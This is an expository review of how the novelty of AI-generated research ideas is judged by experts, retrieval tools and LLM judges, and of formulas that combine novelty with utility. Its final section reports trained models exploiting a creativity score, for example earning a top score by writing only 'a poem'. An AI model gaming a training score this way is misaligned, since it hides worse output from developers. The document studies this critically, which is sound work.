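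Other systems give a score. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, convert the similarity between an idea and the retrieved papers into a number from 0 to 5, ask a language model for its own estimate on the same scale, and combine the two:

novelty = 0.7 × similarity score + 0.3 × model's estimate

An idea with a similarity score of 2 and a model's estimate of 4 ends up at 2.6.

Both methods depend on the search for earlier papers. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) checked claims about novelty in human and AI reviews of 600 machine-learning papers. For each claim, a program retrieved earlier papers, and a language model rated how well each one supported the claim, from −2 to +2. Loc and colleagues report that calling a paper new gains support whenever the search finds no close match, while calling it not new gets full support only if the search finds a specific paper that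 anticipates it. Claims of novelty had better support than denials for every type of reviewer, human or AI.

A weak search therefore makes old ideas look new. Researchers who audited the retrieval found that it had recovered only 34% of the works that reviewers cited, and they judged the evidence sufficient for 17% of the claims. If 50 of 100 ideas have already appeared in print and a search finds the earlier paper 34% of the time, it catches 17 old ideas and misses 33. If every idea without a match passes as new, 83 ideas pass, and about 40% of them are old.

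Averaging adds to the problem. *PRISM* scores each claim by the average support from its three most relevant papers, weighted by relevance, so that one false match can't decide the result. Suppose a reviewer calls an idea new. The most relevant paper (weight 0.9) contradicts this and scores −2, while two less relevant papers (weights 0.6 and 0.5) score +2 because they don't match the idea. The weighted average is 0.2, or 0.55 on the final scale from 0 to 1. The claim therefore scores above the midpoint, although one paper that already contains the idea should be enough to refute it.

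These scores also favour agreeable reviewers. SEA, an AI reviewer trained on peer reviews, called the contribution novel in 83% of its novelty claims, compared with 62% for human reviewers. Its claims also had the highest support score (0.854 against 0.802).

### How far experts agree

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 language technology researchers to write one proposal each, and had an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same seven topics. 79 reviewers, who had all published in the field, scored anonymous proposals from 1 to 10. On average, they scored the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The researchers may not have offered their best work, since 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot.

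Reviewers agreed very little on individual ideas. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) compared the novelty scores that different reviewers gave to the same idea, for 98 ideas from the study. The scores matched exactly in 19.6% of comparisons and were within one point of each other in 49.1%. This is close to chance, since random scores drawn from a bell curve with the same standard deviation (about 1.8 points) would match about 16% of the time and be within one point about 44% of the time. The difference between the AI's and the people's average scores is more reliable, because each average covers more than 100 reviews.

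Si and colleagues also measured how often two halves of an idea's reviewers agreed on whether it belonged near the top or the bottom, based on all their scores and not only novelty. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement on full papers at two machine-learning conferences was 66.0% and 71.9%, so judging a bare idea is probably harder than judging finished work.

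Experts agree more when the field is narrow. In *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024), six experts rated 22 ideas about partial differential equations. The reliability of their average originality rating was 0.823, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between any two experts.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

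A follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether the AI's lead would last once researchers carried out the ideas. It randomly assigned ideas from the first study to researchers, 43 of whom completed the work. They had three months, spent about 100 hours each on average and wrote short papers. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the finished projects.

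| Average score, 1 to 10 | 19 ideas by people: proposal | Finished project | 24 ideas by AI: proposal | Finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Novelty scores fell by about a point for the AI's ideas and by almost nothing for the people's ideas. The finished projects from the two sources didn't differ significantly on any measure when each idea counted once.

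Poor results can explain the drop in excitement, but they shouldn't make a method less new. Presentation may have affected the novelty ratings, since the AI's proposals averaged 1,186 words and the people's 902, whereas in the follow-up researchers wrote up both kinds of idea in the same format. The finished papers may also have made it easier to see how close a method was to earlier ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also covers only ideas about prompting, and the AI's ideas came from a 2024 model.

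### Proposals that repeat existing work

Reviewers usually judge novelty from memory and a brief search. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that resembled 50 research documents written by AI. The experts found that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from existing work, without crediting the source. Automatic plagiarism detectors missed the copying.

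With 50 documents, the true rate could be from about 14% to 37%. The measured rate could also be too low, because experts can only report sources that the search turns up. To tell whether AI copies more than people do, researchers would have to search as hard for the sources of human proposals. Ordinary reviewers find some overlap too. In the first study by Si and colleagues, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that a method wasn't novel, and those reviews covered ideas by both people and AI.

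### Do reviewers mark down unusual ideas?

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject an idea because it is unfamiliar. Si and colleagues' first study doesn't rule this out, although its overall scores correlated much more strongly with novelty (0.725) than with feasibility (0.097). The same reviewer gave a proposal all three scores, so someone who dislikes a strange proposal may give it low marks for everything, including novelty, and the correlation would still be high.

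Novelty is better measured without asking the reviewers, as Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues did in a 2016 study. They had 142 researchers score 150 medical research proposals, and measured each proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had not appeared together in earlier papers. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Proposals with unusual keyword combinations may also be weaker, so the result doesn't prove the reviewers were wrong.

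Tests of AI judges usually take their correct answers from human reviewers. To reduce noise, researchers tend to keep only the ideas on which reviewers agree, which probably removes many of the most unusual ones.

### AI judges on a five-point scale

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a test of how well AI judges novelty, called RINoBench, from papers submitted to the ICLR machine-learning conference for 2022 and 2023. Reviewers had scored each paper's novelty, and Schopf and Färber kept papers whose scores differed by at most one point. They converted each paper's average score to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative") and used a language model to condense the paper into a short idea. This produced 1,381 ideas, 277 of them for testing. The AI judge received the idea, the scale, and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers.

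The table shows the F1 score for each level. For level 4, for example, F1 combines the share of a judge's 4s that are correct with the share of true 4s that the judge finds. A perfect score is 100. The last column shows the average distance from the reviewers' score. The bottom two rows are calculated from the number of test ideas at each level.

| Judge | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average F1 | Average error |
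|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 16.7 | 32.2 | 37.3 | 0 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 0 | 5.6 | 35.6 | 39.7 | 0 | 16.2 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 26.2 | 41.3 | 5.4 | 14.6 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 16.1 | 45.6 | 0 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 45.0 | 0 | 9.5 | 1.04 |
| Random guessing | 8.5 | 20.8 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 15.2 | 18.5 | 1.44 |
| Always answering 3 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0.86 |

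No model correctly identified any idea at level 1, and most missed every idea at level 5. The models rated nearly everything 3 or 4. A judge that answered 3 every time would have a smaller average error than any of them, and random guessing would have a higher average F1. Llama 3.3 70B's figures are almost exactly those of a judge that always answers 4. Schopf and Färber nevertheless take the models' small average errors as a sign that their views don't differ fundamentally from the reviewers'.

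The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. They included between 75% and 90% of the reviewers' points and seldom contained anything invented. Apparently, a judge can list what is old and new in an idea but be unable to decide how much the new part matters.

RINoBench also leaves out the hardest cases. The related papers come from each submission's own citations, and Schopf and Färber discarded ideas if the reviewers' reasons relied on anything else. The test would therefore exclude an idea that a reviewer rejected because of an earlier paper its authors had overlooked.

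### Research questions written by models

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested judges on research questions, which are easier to compare than full proposals. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that a language model reconstructed from 746 well-cited computer science papers. Other models read the earlier work behind each paper and wrote five questions of their own. Two AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, for addressing a gap in research and for being non-obvious.

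Both judges gave high marks to the model-written questions. GPT-5.5's best question in each set averaged 2.79 for originality, against 2.03 for the authors' question. Both judges found a GPT-5.5 question less obvious than the authors' in 27.2% of cases when they saw the questions one at a time, and in 49.1% when they saw them all together.

Sinhahajari and colleagues then had two experts compare GPT-5.5's questions with the authors' in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. The experts judged only how non-obvious the questions were.

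| Judge | GPT-5.5's question wins | Authors' question wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The design explains part of the AI judges' preference for the model's questions. The model had five attempts and the authors had one, so if all six questions were equally good and none tied, one of the model's would come first five times in six, or 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% is therefore weak evidence that it prefers questions written by a model. The extra attempts can't explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions. A more likely source of bias there is that those questions came from published, well-cited papers, which sets a high standard.

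*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports average scores that point the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the novelty of AI-written hypotheses at 6.67 on average and that of the authors' own hypotheses at 4.36. DeepSeek-R1's averages were 7.30 and 6.20. The study's 25,139 expert ratings didn't support the AI judges' conclusion that the AI-written hypotheses were more novel.

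The experts in the RQ-Bench test said that many of the model's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the papers the model had read. Embeddings didn't detect this, because the authors' questions were slightly closer in meaning to those papers than the model's were. Gemini did better when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked it to rate, from 0 to 3, how tightly each question was bound to its sources. GPT-5.5's questions averaged 1.35 and the authors' averaged 0.47. An AI judge can therefore detect narrowness, but it may not count it against novelty unless the prompt mentions it.

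### One sentence in the prompt

Small changes to a prompt can alter an AI judge's verdict. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., October 2026) tested six models as judges: GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It used ideas from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, after the models' training data ended. An idea counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it and the paper was in the top tenth of its area. The less novel ideas came either from papers at the opposite extreme or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote them in one attempt without access to the literature.

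The judge saw two ideas from the same area and had to choose the more novel one. Each verdict combined six answers, three for each order of presentation, and a tie counted as a failure. One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one of the ideas novel and the other not. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs with an AI-written idea, removing the mention of reviewers cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Some of those changes may be from a correct choice to a tie.

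Sternlicht and colleagues label the human idea in each pair as more novel than the AI-written one, but they can't be sure this is always true. They asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs, 25 of which Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, and the professor chose the human idea every time. Even if some labels are wrong, a judge that picks one idea under one prompt and the other idea under another must be wrong at least once.

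A prompt that works for one judge or one set of ideas may fail on another. On pairs of human ideas, the same change of prompt moved Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7. GPT-5.4 looked steadier on these pairs, but its accuracy collapsed on AI-written ideas.

Developers often use AI judges to show that a new system for generating ideas beats an older one. Sternlicht and colleagues simulated this comparison using ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing only the judge's prompt altered between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average, and it moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points.

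### Do reasoning and retrieval help?

Judges may fail because they don't think for long enough or can't look up earlier work. Schopf and Färber conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, consistently do better. Their two best judges, GPT-5 and o3, are reasoning models, but DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, scored below Llama 3.1 8B, a small non-reasoning model. None of these models beat random guessing on average F1.

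Sternlicht and colleagues tested both remedies. In the experiment below, the judge saw one idea at a time and decided whether it was novel enough for a top conference. The numbers are average F1 scores on a mix of novel human ideas and AI-written ones.

| Judge | High reasoning, no search | High reasoning, five related abstracts | Low reasoning, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 81.0 |
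| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 | 69.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 76.6 |

Four of the five judges scored higher with less reasoning, but only GPT-5.4's gain was larger than chance would explain. The related abstracts clearly helped only GPT-5.2. A more thorough search didn't help much either. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model allowed unlimited web searches, scored 78, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6, at ten times the cost. Two purpose-built novelty checkers scored 8 to 29 points below a simple prompt.

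Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which retrieval had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had rightly called a combination of two concepts novel, but dismissed it as a mere combination after seeing separate papers on each concept. In another, the judge had rightly described an idea as a broad mixture of known parts, but then called it novel because the retrieved papers didn't contain it. This is the asymmetry Loc and colleagues describe.

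Retrieval also had mixed effects on written comments about novelty. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models comment on the novelty of 1,684 papers from a language technology conference. Adding retrieved literature lowered 17 models' scores for relevance, which measures how closely the comments follow the claims in the paper's introduction. The lower scores may not mean worse comments, since a comment can score well by repeating the paper's own claims, and 15 of the models had scored higher than human reviewers without retrieval. Retrieval raised GPT-5's score from 0.48 to 0.65 on another measure, which compares the balance of praise and criticism with that of human reviewers.

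There is better evidence that stronger models make better judges. *LigBench* tested whether models could tell which of two conference papers reviewers had rated higher. GPT-4o was right 55% of the time and GPT-5 82%, but the test covered overall quality, contribution and soundness, not novelty. Shen and colleagues report that their AI judge's novelty scores agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Sternlicht and colleagues object that the data predate the judges' training cutoff, so the models may have seen them.

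The most favourable result is for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas from 12 fields on six qualities, including novelty. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B's had 0.43. A judge can correlate with experts more strongly than they correlate with one another, although *Navigating Ideation Space* treats agreement between experts as an upper limit. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.57, a judge that perfectly tracked their shared opinion would correlate with each of them at about 0.75, the square root of 0.57. GPT-6 Astra therefore did about as well as an additional expert would, but could still improve.

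All 72 ideas came from systems running on GPT-6 Astra itself. The test therefore shows that the model can rank AI-written ideas roughly as experts do. It does not show whether the model would overrate them relative to human researchers' ideas, as the judges did in RQ-Bench.

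## How can novelty and utility be combined into one score?

Novelty alone is not enough to rank AI systems, because an idea may be new only because nobody wanted it. Combining separate novelty and utility scores into a single ranking requires deciding how much novelty makes up for a given loss of utility.

### Four rules applied to three ideas

Suppose judges score three ideas from 0 to 1. Idea A is very new but almost useless, C is useful but familiar, and B is in between.

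| Idea | Novelty | Utility | Mean | Product | Rank on novelty if utility is at least 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | Removed |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | First |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.24 | Second |

C has the highest mean score. Averaging lets a high score on novelty or utility make up for a low score on the other, so A ties with B even though hardly anyone could use A.

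B comes first on the product, by a narrow margin. Multiplying favours balance, and a zero on either quality makes the whole score zero.

A utility threshold excludes answers that fall below it. The remaining answers are ranked by novelty alone, so extra utility above the threshold has no effect. At a threshold of 0.1, all three answers pass and A wins. At 0.4, A is excluded and B wins, and at 0.6 only C is left. Whoever sets the threshold can therefore make any of the three win.

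The fourth option is to keep the two scores separate. The evaluator keeps every idea that no other idea beats on both qualities, a set called the *Pareto front*. A is the most novel, C is the most useful, and B is more useful than A and more novel than C, so all three stay. A fourth idea with 0.4 on both would drop out, because B scores higher on both. The evaluator doesn't have to weigh novelty against utility, but the rule often leaves several candidates. It also always keeps the most novel idea, even if that idea is nonsense.

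### Where the scale starts

Adding 0.2 to every score changes the products to 0.33 for A (1.1 × 0.3), 0.49 for B (0.7 × 0.7) and 0.50 for C (0.5 × 1.0). C now ranks above B, although the differences between the ideas' scores are the same. The means all rise by 0.2 and keep their order.

Multiplying novelty by utility requires a *ratio scale*, one with a true zero, such as height or weight. Ratings from 1 to 10 don't have one. An idea rated 10 for novelty and 2 for utility has a product of 20 and ranks above an idea rated 6 and 3, which has 18. If the same judges had used the labels 0 to 9, the products would be 9 and 10, and the second idea would rank higher. Standard scores, which express each rating as a distance above or below the average, are worse. An idea one unit below average on both qualities gets −1 × −1 = 1, the same as an idea one unit above average on both.

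Averaging has a different weakness, which is that rescaling one of the scores can change the ranking. If novelty runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, every novelty score doubles and the means become 0.95, 0.75 and 0.70, which puts A first. Every product also doubles, so the order of the products doesn't change. The Pareto front stays the same under both changes because it depends only on the order of the scores, and a threshold gives the same result if the evaluator adjusts it to match the new scale.

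### Multiplying novelty, utility and surprise

Simonton chose multiplication and added a third factor. In the United States an invention must be new, useful and nonobvious to earn a patent. Simonton turned these criteria into a formula for creativity, with each quality scored from 0 to 1:

C = N × U × S

N is novelty, U is utility and S is surprise, the counterpart of "nonobvious". Simonton objects to adding them because the reinvented wheel and the cinder-block aeroplane would both come out as highly creative. Multiplying them gives both a score of zero, since the wheel has no novelty and the aeroplane has no utility.

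An idea has little surprise, however new and useful it is, if a person with ordinary skill in the field would have found it obvious. Simonton's example is the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to detect the effect that physicists expected from the ether, the medium they thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald explained the result within classical physics, while Einstein's special relativity reached the same equations from principles that broke with it. Simonton counts the two explanations as equally novel and useful, so Einstein's scores higher only because it was more surprising. A critic could reply that relativity was also more novel and explained more, in which case novelty and utility would be enough to rank it higher.

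Very different ideas can get the same score. Simonton notes that an idea with N = 0.5, U = 1 and S = 0.5 is as creative as one with N = 1, U = 0.5 and S = 0.5, since both products are 0.25.

That number looks low for two ideas with such good marks, and Kim and Runco object to the plain product for this reason. Two middling scores of 0.5 give 0.25. If novelty and utility were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, half of all products would fall below about 0.19. They propose a weighted geometric mean instead:

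C = U^α × O^β, where α + β = 1

O stands for originality, their word for novelty. With equal weights this is the square root of the product, so A, B and C score 0.30, 0.50 and 0.49. A zero in either novelty or utility still makes the whole score zero. Taking the square root doesn't change how answers rank, so the equal-weight version makes scores easier to read without altering any decision.

Unequal weights do change decisions. Kim and Runco suggest, as an illustration, that an East Asian setting might give utility a weight of 0.7. C would then rank first with 0.60, followed by B with 0.50 and A with 0.19. If novelty had the 0.7 weight instead, B would rank first with 0.50, followed by A with 0.47 and C with 0.40.

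If a score is a product of several factors, setting any one of them to zero makes the whole score zero. Kim and Runco allow factors beyond novelty and utility, including the maker's intention or authenticity, which they set to zero for anything an AI system produces alone. Every such artifact then scores zero, however new and useful it is. The formula can't be evidence for that conclusion, because setting the factor to zero already assumes it.

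### Ritchie, Varshney and Weisberg

Graeme Ritchie proposed in 2007 to judge a program by its whole output rather than give each artifact a single score. Each artifact is rated for *typicality*, meaning how good an example of its kind it is, and for value. Many of his criteria are proportions, such as the share of the output that is both untypical and valuable. If we treat novelty as the reverse of typicality and set the cut-offs for novelty and value at 0.5, only B is both untypical and valuable, so a program that produced A, B and C would score one in three on this criterion.

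This approach keeps the typicality and value ratings separate until the outputs are counted. The cut-offs determine how much each rating matters, as weights do in an average. Low typicality is also ambiguous, because an untypical poem may be a bold experiment or may not be a poem at all, and only the value rating distinguishes the two.

Lav Varshney asked in 2019 how far novelty and quality can rise together. The measure of novelty was *Bayesian surprise*, here meaning how much a new artifact changes a statistical model of the existing ones. Varshney's limit theorems give the greatest novelty possible at each level of quality. They resemble a standard result about how much information a channel can carry with fixed resources. Among ideas A, B and C, the greatest novelty available is 0.9 if utility must be at least 0.1, 0.5 if it must be at least 0.5, and 0.3 if it must be at least 0.8. A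 stricter requirement never adds options, so the greatest available novelty cannot rise. The limit also depends on how mature the field is, since one unusual dish changes a collection of ten recipes far more than a collection of ten thousand.

This kind of limit applies only to the best artifacts available. An idea that scores 0.2 on both novelty and utility can be improved on both at once.

Robert Weisberg argued in 2015 that creativity should be defined as intentional novelty, without value, which would leave nothing to combine with the novelty score. Judgements of value change over time, so a definition that includes value would make a neglected painting creative decades after the painter's death, even though the painting hadn't changed. Requiring intention excludes accidents and random output, but a cinder-block aeroplane is creative if its builder meant to make something new. A ranking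 on this basis would put A first. Weisberg may be right about the word "creative", but his definition may still be of little help to a laboratory choosing a project, because the laboratory needs to know the project's value anyway.

### What people do when they rate creativity

Jennifer Diedrich, Mathias Benedek and colleagues reported in 2015 that novelty mattered much more than usefulness when people rated the creativity of ideas. Usefulness further raised the ratings of novel ideas but made little difference to the ratings of common ones.

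A mean can't reproduce this pattern, because an extra 0.5 of utility adds the same amount to every idea's score. A product can, because the same increase adds 0.05 to the score of an idea with a novelty of 0.1 and 0.45 to that of an idea with a novelty of 0.9. But a product treats the two qualities alike, so it also gives novelty little weight in useless ideas, whereas the raters gave novelty priority. A formula such as N × (1 + U) fits their behaviour better, and it ranks A first with 0.99, followed by B with 0.75 and C with 0.54. The pattern may depend on the type of idea, since usefulness counted for more in the city projects that Lloyd-Cox and colleagues tested.

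Evidence also suggests that creative answers are intermediate in both novelty and appropriateness. Nakajima and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Heinen and Johnson in which creative verbs, given in response to a noun, fell between random verbs and common ones on both measures.

### A threshold that every model passed

Nakajima and colleagues built that idea into their Conditional Divergent Association Task, which adds a cue word that all ten nouns must relate to. For "unity", the answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The novelty score works as in the original test by Olson and colleagues. Appropriateness measures how close the words are to the cue:

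appropriateness = 100 × (1 + cos(cue, word)), averaged over the first seven valid words

A model passes if its average appropriateness over 539 cues is significantly higher than that of nouns drawn at random. Models that pass are then ranked on novelty alone.

Every model passed at every temperature. The threshold is low because the test checks only for a difference from random words, not for a large one. With about 500 lists on each side, an average about a fifth of a standard deviation above the random one would be enough to pass at the strict 0.1% significance level, so a model could answer many cues with unrelated words and still pass.

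The threshold removed no models, so the final ranking was by novelty alone. Smaller and cheaper models generally ranked higher, though their words tended to fit the cue less well. This is like setting the utility threshold at 0.05 in the example with three ideas and declaring A the winner. Nakajima and colleagues acknowledge that the right minimum is an open question. They also plot both scores, which is more informative. Both small and large models lie on the Pareto front, and no model family leads on both novelty and utility. In a small comparison with 99 lists written by people, the small models' novelty was closer to the human level, while many large models' words were closer to the cue than people's were.

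### Averages that hide their parts

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, define creativity as the mean of novelty and utility. Based on Boden's account of creativity, their framework prompts a language model to search for solutions by borrowing a mechanism from another field, exploring variations within the existing rules, or changing the rules. They tested it on three design problems: controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge, designing an electricity tariff that lowers peak demand, and strengthening ties between groups in a community. Ten PhD students and an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored ten solutions per problem from each method. Feasibility was scored separately and not included in the mean.

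The table shows Gemini's average scores on the community problem for two of the methods, both using GPT-4o. The products are calculated from those averages.

| Method | Novelty | Utility | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 0.675 | 0.370 | 0.522 | 0.250 |
| Exploring within the rules | 0.810 | 0.280 | 0.545 | 0.227 |

Exploring comes out ahead when novelty and utility are averaged but behind when they are multiplied. On Gemini's scores, the best GPT-4o method for each of the three problems is the same under both rules, so the choice of rule affects only the lower ranks here. With ten solutions per method, gaps this small could also be due to chance.

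The combined score also hides how little the judges agreed on novelty. Across 27 averages, one for each method on each problem, Gemini's creativity scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the students'. The correlation was 0.48 for utility alone and 0.22 for novelty alone, and with 27 points, 0.22 is compatible with no relationship. Errors in the two parts may have partly cancelled when Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani averaged them, so the 0.71 is not a good reason to trust the AI judge on novelty.

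A second formula in the same paper shows how mismatched units can leave one term of a sum with almost no effect. For scientific hypotheses, one of the methods removes candidates that score below 50 out of 100 for grounding in the evidence, then ranks the rest by the mean of grounding, insight and justification, minus 1.5 × redundancy/100. If all four scores run from 0 to 100, as the paper describes them, a completely redundant hypothesis loses only 1.5 points, too few to matter in most comparisons.

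### A score from a model's own probabilities

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, calculate both qualities from a language model's probabilities, without a judge. If z is the request and x is the answer, their score is

score = λ_v log p(z | x) − λ_o log p(x | z)

The first term stands for value and is high if the model can easily infer the request from the answer, as a reader can tell from a good sonnet that someone asked for a sonnet. The second term stands for originality and is high if the answer is improbable given the request. The two λs are weights, both set to 1 in the experiments. With equal weights, the formula ranks answers by the ratio p(z | x) / p(x | z), because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying.

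The calculation averages over words so that long texts don't differ from short ones merely through length. Suppose the average probabilities for three answers to a request for a metaphor about time are as follows, with natural logarithms:

| Answer | Request, given the answer | Answer, given the request | Value | Originality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
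| Time is a landlord who raises the rent | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.92 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| A string of random words | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.61 | 9.21 | 4.61 |

The landlord scores higher than the river, as most readers would wish, but the random words score higher than both because their originality more than makes up for their very low value.

Franceschelli and Musolesi reduce this problem by comparing each word's probability with that of the most likely word at the same point. In one test on answers from a small Llama model, the adjustment lowered the average originality score from 0.79 to 0.37 but changed the value score only from −2.41 to −1.88. The adjusted and unadjusted scores ranked answers almost identically. Even so, models trained on the unadjusted score wrote more ungrammatical and repetitive poems.

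### Do quality, novelty and variety rise together?

If one model were best at everything, the choice of rule wouldn't matter. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, tested 17 models, all from 2023 to 2025, on eight tasks in creative writing, divergent thinking, and mathematics and coding. They sorted the tasks' measures into quality, novelty and diversity (variety), rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, and averaged them. The overall score is the mean of the three. Five of the models show the range:

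| Model | Quality | Novelty | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.749 | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.695 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.618 | 0.582 | 0.732 | 0.641 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.526 | 0.490 | 0.632 | 0.549 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.268 | 0.393 | 0.607 | 0.423 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.374 | 0.398 | 0.445 | 0.406 |

Mistral 7B had the lowest quality of all 17 models, yet it finished above Qwen 2.5 7B overall because its output was more varied. Multiplying the three scores would put Qwen 2.5 7B ahead. Only DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 are on the Pareto front, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest diversity.

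Across the 17 models, quality, novelty and diversity rise together on average. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation is 0.88 between quality and novelty, 0.83 between quality and diversity, and 0.78 between novelty and diversity. Much of this reflects the gap between the seven large commercial-scale models and the ten smaller ones, since the large models did better on nearly everything. Among the ten smaller models, the correlation between quality and novelty is only 0.34, and it falls to −0.45 without Qwen 2.5 72B. Ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but a strong correlation across all models doesn't guarantee one among models of similar ability.

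Hou and colleagues found that models that did well on one measure of quality tended to do well on the others, and the same held for diversity. The novelty measures agreed weakly or not at all. For example, a measure of how abruptly the meaning shifts between a story's sentences had a correlation of −0.25 with a measure of whether a program differs from known solutions. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the different comparison sets used to judge novelty in each task. They see the disagreement as a reason to include many novelty measures, but it is also a reason to distrust the average of those measures, which may not measure any one thing.

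*CreativityPrism* counts Olson and colleagues' word-distance test as a measure of diversity, while Nakajima and colleagues' test counts it as a measure of novelty. Hou and colleagues advise users to pick the separate scores that suit their purpose and to treat the overall score only as an aid to comparison.

### When the combined score becomes a training target

A developer can also train a model to raise a combined score, but the model can then exploit any gap between the score and real quality. Franceschelli and Musolesi trained small models on their probability score and saw apparent gains. On NoveltyBench, a Llama model went from 4.31 to 8.71 distinct answers out of ten, while its utility stayed at 3.9. The benchmark gives credit for quality only on distinct answers, so doubling their number without raising utility almost certainly means that the average answer got worse.

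The poems show the trade-off. Asked for a happy sonnet, the untrained Llama model reproduced Robert Louis Stevenson's "My Shadow" nearly word for word. After training, its longest match with a collection of about 84,000 old poems fell from 149 *tokens* (words or word fragments) to 8. But for the kinds of poem used in training, the share of outputs that followed the required line structure also fell, from 36% to 8%. In one case the trained model wrote only "a poem" and earned one of the highest scores, because a reader can guess from those words that the request was for a poem. Adding a penalty for straying too far from the original model largely prevented such outputs and restored much of the structure.

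Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, put a weighted sum inside the training itself. They started from a common method that shows a model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, and adjusts the model towards the preferred one. Their version multiplies the influence of each pair by a weight that depends on the preferred answer:

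weight = λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

All four scores run from 0 to 1, and each λ was either 1 or 0 in the main experiments. Suppose every λ is 1, and one preferred answer scores 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, in the order of the formula, while another scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. Their weights are 2.5 and 1.8, so the first pair counts 39% more in training, although its preferred answer is much lower in quality.

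Surprise is measured as perplexity, which random words increase. Novelty is the absolute difference between how much meaning varies within an answer and how much it usually varies for that prompt, so an unusually monotonous answer also counts as novel. Only answers that people had already preferred received a weight, which keeps out most nonsense.

Ismayilzada and colleagues trained versions of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on about 42,000 pairs from tests of human creativity. Each version did best on the measure it was trained for, and adding the quality score raised quality but lowered the other scores. The same formulas for novelty, diversity and surprise were used in both training and testing, which weakens this evidence because a model that had learned the formulas' quirks would also have scored well.

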